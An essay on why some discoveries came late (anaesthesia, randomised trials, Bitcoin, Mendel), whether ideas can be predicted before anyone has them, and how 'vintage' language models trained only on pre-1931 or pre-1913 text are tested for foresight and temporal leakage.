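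Townes later wondered why nobody had invented the laser by 1930. Whinnery, in *Interactions Between the Science and Technology of Lasers*, thinks 1930s technology was good enough for some lasers, but adds that people had to understand a good deal before the devices became simple. In 1939 the Soviet physicist Valentin Fabrikant proposed amplifying light by stimulated emission, but he didn't pursue it.

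Before the war, the maser therefore failed the premises check because, as with the flatmates, the necessary knowledge was split between different people. Suppose 5,000 physicists understood stimulated emission and one in fifty also knew about feedback. Then only 100 people could have had the idea. If half of the 5,000 learned electronics during the war, that number would rise to 2,500 and the expected wait would fall to a twenty-fifth. Someone who read both the physics and the engineering literature in 1935 could have noticed that "negative absorption" was the physicists' term for what engineers called amplification.

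### Anaesthesia and the medical trial

In October 1804 the Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated on a sixty-year-old woman with breast cancer after making her unconscious with a drink made from several plants, mainly thorn apple and monkshood, both poisonous. He had spent about twenty years testing the recipe on animals and people, and according to the traditional account his wife went blind as a result. Japan had very little contact with Europe, and Hanaoka made his pupils keep the recipe secret, so surgeons elsewhere learned nothing from him.

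European and American surgeons could have used easier drugs long before they did. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, and in 1800 Humphry Davy suggested using nitrous oxide in surgery. People inhaled both for fun. The American doctor Crawford Long noticed that guests at ether parties bruised themselves without feeling it, and in 1842 he removed a growth from a patient's neck under ether. He published nothing until 1849. The dentist William Morton demonstrated ether in Boston in October 1846, and surgeons in London were using it by the end of that year.

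By 1800 anaesthesia passed the first two checks, because one person could know both that these gases dull pain and that surgery hurts, and it was a short step from there to trying the gases in surgery. There was some evidence too, though nobody knew whether a dose strong enough for an operation was safe. Motives were mixed, because patients badly wanted relief but many surgeons believed that pain was unavoidable and took pride in working fast.

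Testing was also dangerous. Suppose a new drug has a 5% chance of killing each patient, and a doctor needs thirty trials to find the right dose. The chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. A surgeon might lose his reputation if a patient died of an experimental drug, but not if a patient screamed during an operation, because that was normal. Ether reduced the risk of death because a patient who stops inhaling it usually wakes within minutes, whereas a doctor can't withdraw a drug once the patient has drunk it. A guest at an ether party could have noticed all this by asking why people used ether for entertainment but never for surgery.

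Custom held back the randomised trial even longer. In such a trial, researchers assign treatment by chance, which, as Norton explains, makes it unlikely that the two groups differ systematically in other ways. The Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont described something similar in a book published in 1648. He challenged other doctors to divide several hundred sick people by lot, bleed only one group and count the funerals in each, but nobody accepted.

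Van Helmont made his proposal six years before Pascal and Fermat's letters, so the ancient understanding of lots as a way to treat people equally was enough for a fair comparison, without probability theory. Probability theory later helped researchers judge whether a difference might be due to luck, and in the 1920s Ronald Fisher made random allocation a standard part of agricultural experiments.

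The best-known early medical example is the British trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic, in patients with tuberculosis. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to decide which patients received the drug. According to the 1948 report, 4 of the 55 patients who received it died within six months, compared with 14 of the 52 who did not. If the drug had been useless, the chance of a difference this large in its favour would have been less than 1%. Hill's team could defend withholding the drug because Britain had too little of it to treat everyone.

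Doctors had long thought they owed each patient their best judgement, and choosing a treatment by lot seemed to abandon that duty. Random assignment passes the premises and inference checks long before 1948 but fails the motive check. A doctor in van Helmont's time could have noticed that doctors had argued about bleeding for centuries, each citing his own successful cases, and had no agreed way to settle the question.

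### Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a digital currency that works without a bank. Digital coins are easy to copy, so somebody must keep a list of payments to stop people spending the same coin twice. In Bitcoin, thousands of computers keep copies of this list. To add a page, a computer must solve a puzzle by trial and error, which takes the whole network about ten minutes. If two versions of the list appear, everyone accepts the one that took more computing work.

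The writer Gwern Branwen noticed how old the parts of this system were. Gwern (2011), in *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better*, gives these dates:

| Component | Date |
|---|---|
| Hash trees, which summarise many records in one short code | 1979 |
| Public-key cryptography, which lets people sign payments | 1980 |
| Cryptographic timestamps | 1991 |
| Proof of work, the use of hard puzzles to limit abuse | 1992–93 |
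| Modern peer-to-peer networks and practical methods for agreeing despite faulty computers | from 1999 |
| SHA-256, the function behind Bitcoin's puzzles | 2001 |

An unknown person using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published Bitcoin's design in 2008. Gwern says its parts had been ready for at least eight years. One of them, the hash function SHA-256, was only seven years old, but Nakamoto could have used an older function.

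Gwern attributes the delay to the ugliness of the design. Cryptographers like efficient systems with proofs of security, but Bitcoin deliberately wastes computing power and offers no certainty that a payment is final. Suppose an attacker controls 10% of the computing power and is six pages behind the honest version. His chance of ever catching up is (0.1/0.9)^6, or about two in a million. That is good enough for most payments, but it doesn't prove the system secure. The chance rises with the attacker's share of the computing power, and he is certain to catch up if he controls more than half.

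The early reactions support Gwern. Critics on a cryptography mailing list objected that the system would need too much storage and that its specification was vague. Nick Szabo, who had designed a similar currency in 1998, recalled that nearly everyone thought the general idea was very bad, and that only two other people he knew of liked it enough to pursue it before Nakamoto did. But Szabo mostly blamed people's beliefs about money, since some had no interest in private currencies and others thought a currency must have intrinsic value.

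The programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn disagreed more strongly. He had been trying on and off for fifteen years to invent a decentralised payment system, and had not been sure one was possible. He thought Nakamoto had made a real technical advance that seemed obvious only in retrospect. His account is better evidence than most claims about hindsight because he had looked for the idea and had not found it.

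Blockworks' *Why Bitcoin may not have been possible in the ’90s* suggests that computers may have been too weak. A rough calculation suggests that weak computers would have limited the currency but not ruled it out. If 10,000 people each made one 250-byte payment a day, the list of payments would grow by 2.5 megabytes a day. A mid-1990s modem could download that in about twelve minutes, but a year's payments would fill most of a typical home computer's disk. Gwern points out that most users could have discarded all but the recent part of the list.

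Bitcoin therefore passes the premises check by about 2000. Whether it passes the inference check depends on how much Nakamoto added, which Gwern probably underrates. Motive was clearly an obstacle, since even people who understood the idea disliked it. A cryptographer in 2000 could have noticed that many digital currencies had failed along with the companies that ran them, and asked how much efficiency would be worth giving up to avoid that.

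### Published and ignored

Mendel had a motive, the evidence and a valid argument, and he published his work. In one experiment, he crossed pea plants grown from round seeds with plants grown from wrinkled ones. All the hybrid seeds were round, but the next generation had 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to three to one. We should expect this ratio if each hybrid carries one round and one wrinkled unit and is equally likely to pass on either, because a quarter of the offspring then receive two wrinkled units. Mendel presented his results in 1865, but few biologists took an interest until three botanists drew attention to the same rules in 1900.

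The geneticist Bentley Glass (1974) suggested that plant breeders were so absorbed in the origin of species that they cared only about crosses between species. The botanist Carl Nägeli, who corresponded with Mendel, paid little attention to crosses between varieties of pea. If Glass is right, Darwin's success helped distract botanists and breeders from Mendel's theory of inheritance, which Darwin needed.

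The molecular biologist Gunther Stent offered a more general explanation in 1972. He called a discovery premature if people cannot connect its implications to accepted knowledge by "a series of simple logical steps" (quoted by Greenberg in *A&O READING*). His example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that genes are made of DNA, which most biochemists thought was too monotonous to carry information. *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery* disputes the example, and at least one chemist, Erwin Chargaff, had turned to studying DNA because of Avery's paper.

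Mendel's units also had no known physical basis in 1866. By 1900 biologists had watched chromosomes divide and pass into new cells, which gave the units a plausible physical location. According to UC Press' *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, Stent thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims. This is generally sensible, because most claims that don't connect to existing knowledge are wrong.

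But Mendel's paper had some connection to other work. Anyone who read it alongside Jenkin's 1867 review could have seen that the pea results might answer Jenkin's objection about blending, though they would still have had to show that other species behave like peas. Mendel's theory therefore passed all four checks for him, but almost nobody else had a reason to read about peas.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured how often scientists recognise papers late. They used 22 million papers from more than a century. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year it came out to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the actual count fell below the line:

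B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

Here ℓ_t is the height of the line in year t, c_t is the number of citations that year, and the sum runs up to the year with the most citations. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. A paper with no citations until its tenth year, when it gets twenty, scores 90. If those twenty citations first come in its fiftieth year instead, it scores 490.

A 1906 paper on how substances in solution stick to surfaces had the highest score, 11,600, and became popular in 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising data, also became popular that year. Ke and colleagues found that scores ranged continuously from ordinary papers to cases like these. Chance doesn't explain the high scores. When the researchers randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, the highest score was 30, while one real physics paper had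 1,722.

Late recognition is therefore not rare, but long delays are less common than this might suggest. A score of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%, so the paper that waited only ten years would easily qualify, while the top thousand requires about 318. For roughly 80% of those thousand papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, which suggests that many late papers took off when researchers in another field found a use for them. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) also reports that more than half of the late-recognised papers in physics, chemistry and engineering were about applications.

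Citations can make an idea's wait look longer than it was. Ke and colleagues date the awakening of a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen to 1994, but John Bell had based his theorem on it in 1964. Statisticians had also been using principal components since the 1930s, often without citing Pearson. But the data can't include valuable papers that nobody has rediscovered yet.

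### Which causes can people see in advance?

Danger and custom are the easiest causes of delay to recognise at the time. Surgeons knew that patients suffered, and anyone at an ether party could see that the gas dulled pain. People can list untried things that would obviously be useful and ask why nobody has tried them. But the fear is often justified, because for every drug like ether there were many poisons that would only have killed the patient.

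People can also see that researchers in two fields don't read each other's work, even if they can't tell what they are missing. Researchers now search for findings hidden across unconnected papers, and someone could have compared physics and radio engineering in the same way in 1935. Ignored papers are harder to use because there are so many of them. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) also summarises an earlier study in which the bibliometrician Anthony van Raan found that the longer a paper had gone almost uncited, the less likely it was to be recognised later.

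People notice an unattractive combination of ideas only after someone proposes it. Critics can then ask whether they have shown that it will fail or just dislike it. Before 2008, people knew that no decentralised currency had succeeded, but they couldn't tell whether a solution would be ugly, very difficult or impossible.

A missing concept is the hardest obstacle to see, because people can't list a concept they don't have. At most, they can notice a gap in their explanations, such as when nobody can analyse a popular game.

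Several of these causes delayed the discovery of natural selection. Lucretius and Blyth had no concept of a species as a changing population of different individuals, so neither could easily have seen what his account was missing. By the 1830s the useful facts were spread among breeders, geologists and collectors, and Matthew's theory was already in print. A determined reader could have found it, but had little reason to look in a book about naval timber.

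Before 1936, people lacked the main concept they needed to think of an intelligence explosion, Turing's general-purpose computing machine. For the next two decades, few people had a reason to combine his idea with machine design. After 1959 the hypothesis was in print but attracted little interest for years. It doesn't fit Stent's definition of a premature discovery very well, though, because a computer scientist could easily follow Good's first three premises. The fourth depended on how quickly returns would fall. People in 1965 could see that they didn't know this, but they had no machine good enough to measure it.

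## Can anyone predict an idea before having it?

People can often describe what they don't know, as Good's readers could with the returns to machine design. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that logic limits how much more they can say about it before they discover it.

### Popper's argument

Popper's target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to predict the course of history from its laws or trends, as Marx's did. By 1935 he had arguments that historicism was a poor method, according to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, but he claimed to have refuted it only in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the refutation in five steps:

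1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

The first premise is hard to deny. Malthus expected hunger to keep human numbers down, but farmers later learned to grow far more food. McDonough adds that capitalists could read Marx's account of how capitalism would collapse and change their ways to prevent it. Marx's theory did not allow for what he added to human knowledge by publishing it.

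The second premise is more doubtful. Popper defended it by arguing that if knowledge grows, we cannot "anticipate" today what we shall know only tomorrow. McDonough quotes the sentence with "know" instead of "anticipate", which makes it trivially true, since nobody can learn tomorrow what they already know today. But anticipating can mean much less than knowing. A chemist who expects somebody to find a metal of a certain weight has anticipated the discovery without yet knowing that the metal exists.

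Popper also had a stricter proof that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, to work out what it would conclude next year, a machine would have to go through every step leading to that conclusion, and it could not finish them early. People can still predict what somebody else will learn. Teachers who predict in autumn that their pupils will be able to do long division by summer are usually right, because they can already do it themselves. But nobody already has the ideas that are new to humanity as a whole, so the proof does apply to those.

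Even if we accept both premises, the third step follows only for the parts of history that depend on the details of new knowledge. A government can count its ten-year-olds to estimate how many twenty-year-olds the country will have in ten years, without knowing what anyone will discover. Popper himself accepted that economists can predict what will happen under certain conditions. Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx, too, only pointed to tendencies, in which case Popper was wrong to count him as a historicist.

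### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since stating the prediction requires the concept.

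As Dallas Baptist University's teaching outline *After Virtue, 3rd edition* notes, he also warned that people can often explain an innovation afterwards even though they could not have predicted it. For example, Huxley found Darwin's theory obvious once he had read it, but that doesn't show that he could have reached it himself.

MacIntyre's argument shows only that nobody can fully describe a new concept and leave somebody else to think of it. The man in the story could have predicted instead that someone would find a way to move a heavy load with a tenth of the effort of dragging it. His friend would have understood the prediction, and they could have agreed on how to check it, without either of them thinking of a wheel.

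Someone who already has an idea can also predict that other people will come up with it. Darwin explained natural selection to Lyell in 1856, and Lyell urged him to publish before somebody else did. When Wallace's paper arrived two years later, Darwin wrote to Lyell that Lyell's warning had "come true with a vengeance".

### Gaps in a pattern

The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev made the most famous prediction of undiscovered things. In 1869 he arranged the known elements by atomic weight and found that similar chemical properties recurred at intervals. He had to leave some places empty to keep similar elements together, and by 1871 he had described three of the missing elements in detail. He called the one that followed aluminium in its group eka-aluminium, from the Sanskrit for "one".

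Mendeleev worked out the missing values from an element's neighbours in the periodic table. We can check the method on selenium, which chemists already knew. Its neighbours are sulphur (atomic weight 32), tellurium (128), arsenic (75) and bromine (80). Their average is 78.75, close to selenium's actual weight of 79.

In 1875 the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium by examining the light it gives off. According to *Prediction and the Periodic Table* (Scerri and Worrall, 2001), he had not heard of Mendeleev's prediction of the element, so he could not have been looking for a match.

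| Property | Eka-aluminium (predicted) | Gallium (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 68 | 69.7 |
| Density | 6.0 g/cm³ | 5.9 g/cm³ |
| Melting point | Low | 30 °C |
| Oxide | Two atoms of metal to three of oxygen | The same |
| Density of oxide | 5.5 g/cm³ | 5.9 g/cm³ |
| Chloride | Evaporates easily | The same |

Lecoq first measured gallium's density as 4.7, and got 5.9 only with a purer sample. Mendeleev's prediction of the melting point was partly wrong. Scerri and Worrall report that he expected it to lie between those of aluminium (about 660 °C) and indium (about 157 °C), but gallium melts in the hand. In *The limits of Mendeleev's insight* (2019), Stewart doubts that anyone could have foreseen this.

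Chemists found the other two elements, scandium and germanium, in 1879 and 1886. But Scerri and Worrall argue that people remember these three successes and forget the failures. They cite a list of nine other predictions, of which five came true. One of the four failures was coronium, a supposed element in the sun's outer atmosphere that turned out to be iron that had lost many of its electrons. Stewart notes that Mendeleev also predicted nonexistent elements where the rare earths belong. The rare earths are a family of very similar metals that did not fit his columns.

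Mendeleev's strangest prediction was newtonium, an element he thought made up the ether, which physicists had believed carried light. In 1904 he estimated its atomic weight from the ratios between the weights of the noble gases. Xenon is 1.56 times as heavy as krypton, krypton is about 2.15 times as heavy as argon, and argon is nearly ten times as heavy as helium. He extended this series and guessed that helium would be 23.6 times as heavy as newtonium, which gave newtonium an atomic weight of 4/23.6, or 0.17. He put as much effort into this prediction as he had into gallium and thought it "impossible to deny" that elements lighter than hydrogen existed.

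Gallium had known elements on both sides of it, whereas newtonium lay beyond the edge of the table. Filling a gap is usually safer than extending a series, but the mistakes about the rare earths were well inside the table. Gaps also show only what is missing from existing columns. Mendeleev did not predict the noble gases, such as argon, which needed a new column.

Other chemists saw some of the same gaps. Scerri and Worrall mention that William Odling left spaces for gallium and germanium in 1864, and that John Newlands predicted an element of weight 73 the next year (germanium's is 72.6). They also argue that gallium would have supported Mendeleev's table just as well if Lecoq had found it in 1868, before the table existed. They may be right about evidence for a theory, but a forecaster does need to make the prediction before the discovery, because otherwise nobody can be sure he could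 have made it without knowing the answer.

MacIntyre could accept all of this. Mendeleev already had the concept of an element, and the gap he left for gallium stood for one more of them. He did not predict why the elements' properties recur, which physicists explained in the twentieth century by the charge of the nucleus and the arrangement of the electrons.

Someone in 1800 could have drawn up a rough table of the kinds of order in nature and their explanations. Gravity accounted for the orbits of the planets, and Hutton had explained landscapes by erosion and heat. The table would have had a gap, because nobody had a convincing natural explanation of why animals suit their ways of life. But the other entries gave little idea of what would fill it. They might even have suggested an exact law like Newton's, which is what Herschel wanted.

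For the intelligence explosion, the pattern would be a list of tasks at which machines had surpassed people. By 1950 the list included lifting, weaving and arithmetic, and designing machines was a plausible later entry. The explosion itself is more like newtonium, because none of these machines had designed a better machine.

### Existence proofs

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to an example. Birds prove that things heavier than air can fly, and people knew this long before they had any theory of flight.

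The proof covers only things sufficiently like the example. The heaviest flying birds weigh about 20 kilograms, far less than the Wright brothers' aeroplane. A bird twice as big in every direction would weigh eight times as much but have only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing would have to carry twice the load. The astronomer Simon Newcomb used this argument in 1901 to cast doubt on flying machines. But lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger bird or machine can make up the difference by flying about 1.4 times as fast, if it has the power. Birds were also a poor guide to the method, since inventors who copied them built flapping wings.

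An eye proves that something can produce eyes, which creationists already accepted. For someone in 1800, a chick was a better example, because it showed that natural processes can build a complicated animal. It forms in three weeks inside a warm egg, with eyes and a beating heart, without anyone putting the parts together. A sceptic could reply that the egg came from a hen, and that the chick's design must originally have come from somewhere. Breeders had also proved that selection can change animals, but their proof covered only changes as small as those they had made.

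If physicalism is true, the human brain proves that about 1.4 kilograms of matter, using roughly 20 watts, can think. This supports half of Good's first premise, that a machine could match a person. It can't show that people can build such a machine, or that anything could be much cleverer than the cleverest human. Nobody knows of an example of the feedback loop, in which a mind redesigns itself to be better at redesigning itself.

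### Calculating from physical limits

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, showed in 1903 that rockets could reach space, more than half a century before one put a satellite into orbit. A rocket moves forward by throwing gas backward. From the conservation of momentum he derived

Δv = u · ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass at the start and m₁ is the mass once the fuel is gone. Leaving the earth for good takes about 11.2 kilometres per second, ignoring losses to air and gravity. With an exhaust speed of 2 kilometres per second, which is more than gunpowder gives, the rocket must start out about 270 times as heavy as it finishes. With hydrogen and oxygen, at about 4.4, the ratio falls to 13. Tsiolkovsky recommended liquid hydrogen and oxygen, though he could not build the engine.

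He had therefore worked out what a successful rocket must do before anyone knew how to build one. But he already had the idea of a space rocket, and he used his equation to find what followed from it.

The American engineer Eric Drexler turned this into a general method. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he agreed that nobody can predict the content of new science, but he thought engineers could work out what known physics allows before they have the tools to build it. His main example was machinery that assembles products molecule by molecule. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he chose designs because they were easy to analyse, such as computers made of sliding rods, and allowed wide safety margins. He claimed that future engineers could do at least this well, not that they would build these designs.

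The chemist Richard Smalley objected that mechanical fingers would be too thick and too sticky to put individual atoms in place. Nobody has built the kind of factory Drexler described, so the dispute remains open. A calculation like Drexler's can also fail because of an effect the author doesn't know about, as Thomson's estimate of the earth's age did.

Little about natural selection could be calculated before someone had the idea. Linnaeus's arithmetic about the annual plant shows that most seeds must die, however species originated. But anyone who adds that the survivors differ from the dead in ways their offspring inherit has already thought of natural selection. MacIntyre's argument is strongest for short ideas like this one, because describing the solution is most of the work of finding it.

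Calculation is more useful for predicting the idea of an intelligence explosion. In 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz timed the signals in a frog's nerves at about 30 metres per second. In the same year, two French physicists found that electrical signals in telegraph wires travelled at about 100,000 kilometres per second or more, at least three million times as fast. A reader of both results could have concluded that nerves send signals at far below the physical limit, which would have been a reason to suspect that machines might one day think faster than people. The results would not have shown whether each improvement makes the next one easier, and no known physical limit answers that question.

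### A forecast from 1800

Somebody in 1800 could have predicted that naturalists would find a natural explanation of adaptation, but Immanuel Kant, a leading philosopher of the day, had predicted in 1790 that they wouldn't. He wrote that it was absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade of grass by natural laws not arranged by design.

An opponent of Kant could have pointed to the record. Newton thought the orderly arrangement of the planets required God, but in 1796 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested that a shrinking cloud of hot gas had produced it. Benjamin Franklin had shown that lightning is electricity. Laplace had also published a rule for estimating chances from such a record. If something has happened s times out of n, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will happen next time is

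(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose the opponent lists five mysteries and thinks all five have been given natural explanations. The rule gives 6/7, or 86%. If he adds five that have not, such as heredity and the origin of life, it gives 6/12, or 50%. The rule doesn't determine which list to use, and people remember solved mysteries more easily than unsolved ones. Still, any forecast of 50% or higher would have been reasonable.

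The prediction would also have been useful, since a naturalist who believed it would have had a reason to look for a cause, as Wallace did after reading Chambers. But it would not have told him where to look. In May 1800 Lamarck began teaching in Paris that species change, and he later explained their adaptations as the inherited effects of habits. His theory was mostly wrong, but anyone who had predicted a natural explanation might have cited it as proof that Kant was mistaken.

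### What can people score?

To settle such a bet fairly, both sides must agree beforehand on what would count and by when. If the forecaster also gives a probability p, others can score it with

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

A forecast about an unknown idea can meet these conditions if it describes the problem in words people already have and leaves the solution open.

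| Statement | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|
| Someone will have a revolutionary idea about living things | No, because nobody has agreed what would count |
| Naturalists will explain adaptation without a designer | No, because without a date it can never prove false |
| By 1900 most professors of zoology in Britain will accept such an explanation (60%) | Yes, by asking them |
| By 1890 chemists will isolate a metal with an atomic weight between 65 and 71 that forms the predicted oxide (80%) | Yes, by weighing and analysing it |
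| Machines will cause an intelligence explosion | No, unless someone specifies a speed and a date |

The exact wording of a forecast can decide whether it is right. Biologists accepted evolution long before they accepted natural selection, so a forecaster who predicted that they would accept evolution by 1900 would probably have been right, but the same prediction about natural selection would probably have been wrong.

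Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would cause an intelligence explosion is conditional, so nobody can test it until such a machine exists. Even then, people would have to agree on a measure, such as whether AI research speeds up tenfold within two years without more computers or human researchers. Good also gave a rough probability that the machine would be built by 2000. That forecast could be tested, and it was wrong.

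## Can a language model trained only on old texts find later ideas?

Anyone who asks what Democritus could have worked out already knows about natural selection, and experiments suggest that people can't set such knowledge aside. A language model may avoid this problem, because it learns to predict text from documents its developers choose, and they can leave out everything written after a certain date. Researchers call such a model a vintage language model, and they can ask it questions that people answered only after that date.

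This suggests a better version of Muehlhauser's question: what is the least that somebody would have had to tell Democritus? For natural selection, the hints might build up like this:

1. How do animals come to suit their ways of life?
2. Today's species descend from different ones.
3. Animals in one litter differ, and most die before they breed.
4. Breeders change a flock by choosing which sheep to mate.
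5. Does anything in nature do the breeder's work?

Someone who needs only the question in line 1 is already close to the theory, but by line 5 the hints supply nearly all of it. Hutton knew what is in lines 3 and 4 and still thought species were fixed, so line 2 may be the most valuable hint. Researchers could test this by giving a model different lines and counting how many of 1,000 answers contain the theory.

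Researchers can't run the test on Democritus's own culture, because too little Greek text survives. The main digital collection of Greek literature holds about 110 million words, even though it includes texts up to the end of the Byzantine Empire. That is less than 1/500 of the text used to train talkie, a vintage model released in 2026.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

People were finding overlooked ideas in published texts long before language models existed. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which small arteries in the fingers tighten in the cold. He did no experiment and relied on published papers. Some reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and that their platelets, the cells that start clots, clumped too readily. Others reported that fish oil thins the blood, reduces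 clumping and helps arteries relax. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, and Swanson found nobody who had already suggested the treatment.

In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and two colleagues reported a trial that compared fish oil with olive oil in patients with Raynaud's. Among those whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease, cold water no longer brought on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. If fish oil did nothing, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 12% of the time. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit. The trial supports Swanson's idea but doesn't prove it.

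Swanson reasoned that if A affects B, and B matters in C, then A may affect C. The hard part is choosing which chain to follow. If a substance affects 50 things in the body and each plays a part in 50 diseases, there are 2,500 chains, and most lead to no discovery. Fish oil stood out because several chains connected it to the same disease. Two years later, Swanson connected magnesium with migraine through eleven such links.

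The fish oil idea failed the premises check because different people held the two halves of the argument. A language model should do well on such cases because its developers can train it on both literatures. But this also limits what we can learn about history from a vintage model. Its training data combines the writings of breeders, anatomists and philosophers who never met, and the person who types the question supplies the motive. If the model produced natural selection, we would learn that the written knowledge of the time was sufficient, but not that any one person had all of it or a reason to use it.

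### The vintage models

An early example is GPT-1914, a prototype trained on books from 1880 to 1914. It has 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) uses it alongside modern models. The programmer Simon Willison describes an even smaller model, Mr. Chatterbox, trained on 28,035 nineteenth-century books.

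In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a much larger model, talkie (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents. TypewriterLM followed in June, with a cutoff of 1913. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested it and several other models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, on which guessing would score about 25%.

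| Model | Parameters | Training text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1837–1899 | 33.9% | 22.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1800–1875 | 30.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | Before 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1700–1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | Before 1931 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 4 billion | Up to 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

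Levine and colleagues also measured how well talkie could anticipate the future, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. For each one they calculated

surprise = −log₂(P) / L

where P is the probability that the model gives the description and L is its length in bytes, roughly the number of letters. Small differences matter. If surprise rises from 1.0 to 1.1 on a sentence of 100 letters, the sentence has become 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times less probable.

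Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for TypewriterLM around 1913, while a modern model's surprise stayed roughly level. These results are good evidence that the training text mostly predates the cutoffs, but weaker evidence about foresight. A description of a 1957 event may be improbable because it contains the word "Sputnik", even if the model assigns a reasonable probability to someone launching a satellite. A better test would describe real and invented events in words from before the cutoff and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them.

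Talkie's developers planned a successor at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for the summer of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still called talkie one of the largest vintage models, and there is no sign that the successor has appeared.

### How later knowledge gets in

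When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed three of his laws. (Levine and colleagues attribute this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another.) The larger model also produced details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. These are examples of temporal leakage, in which later information gets into the training text.

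Some later text gets into the training data because of how libraries date documents. A modern document may carry the wrong date, and an old book may have a later introduction or footnote. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to journals in their collection. The catalogue listed each journal under the year it began, so volumes from decades later passed the date filter.

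Older programs that turn scanned pages into text make many mistakes. Newer ones based on language models make fewer, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts. The final stage of training can also introduce modern influences. To make talkie hold a conversation, its developers used modern Claude models to judge its answers and to chat with it, and after this training a smaller version wrote numbered lists like those on a website. Luo and colleagues avoided part of the problem by allowing TypewriterLM's practice answers to contain only words from a particular old passage, plus common words such as "the", though modern models still wrote or selected some of the material.

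Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking the models about 1,744 historical events. The conversational version of talkie gave correct information about 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it, or about nine events. TypewriterLM's two conversational versions each gave correct information about roughly 20% of earlier events, and 0.3% and 0.6% of later ones. The rates for later events are low partly because a model that fails to recall many events in its training text will also fail to recall many leaked ones. Dividing the later rate by the earlier one roughly corrects for this, and suggests that about 2% of later events leaked into talkie's training text and 1.5% to 3% into TypewriterLM's.

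These rates matter for a test of discovery, though they would hardly matter for a study of old-fashioned manners. A 100-token passage explaining natural selection or relativity would be only one part in 2.6 billion of talkie's training text, but it might be enough to spoil the test.

Telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain date works badly, though it would be much easier than training one only on old texts. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 such an instruction and asked whether various later events had ever occurred. The model failed to answer as if from the past 28% of the time, and still failed about 10% of the time with the best instructions they tried.

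Questions that depended on later events without naming them were harder. GPT-4o gave the answer that was right for the chosen date on 51% of these, but only 25% when the researchers asked it to think step by step. They suspect the extra reasoning brought up more facts from after the cutoff. If so, a modern model's careful derivation of natural selection "from what people knew in 1830" would be especially untrustworthy.

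### From Python to relativity

Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn something that nobody before 1931 had seen. They gave the models a few short programs in Python, a language from 1991, and asked for new ones. The models' correct answers were all either single lines, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to the examples. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write one that decodes it. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

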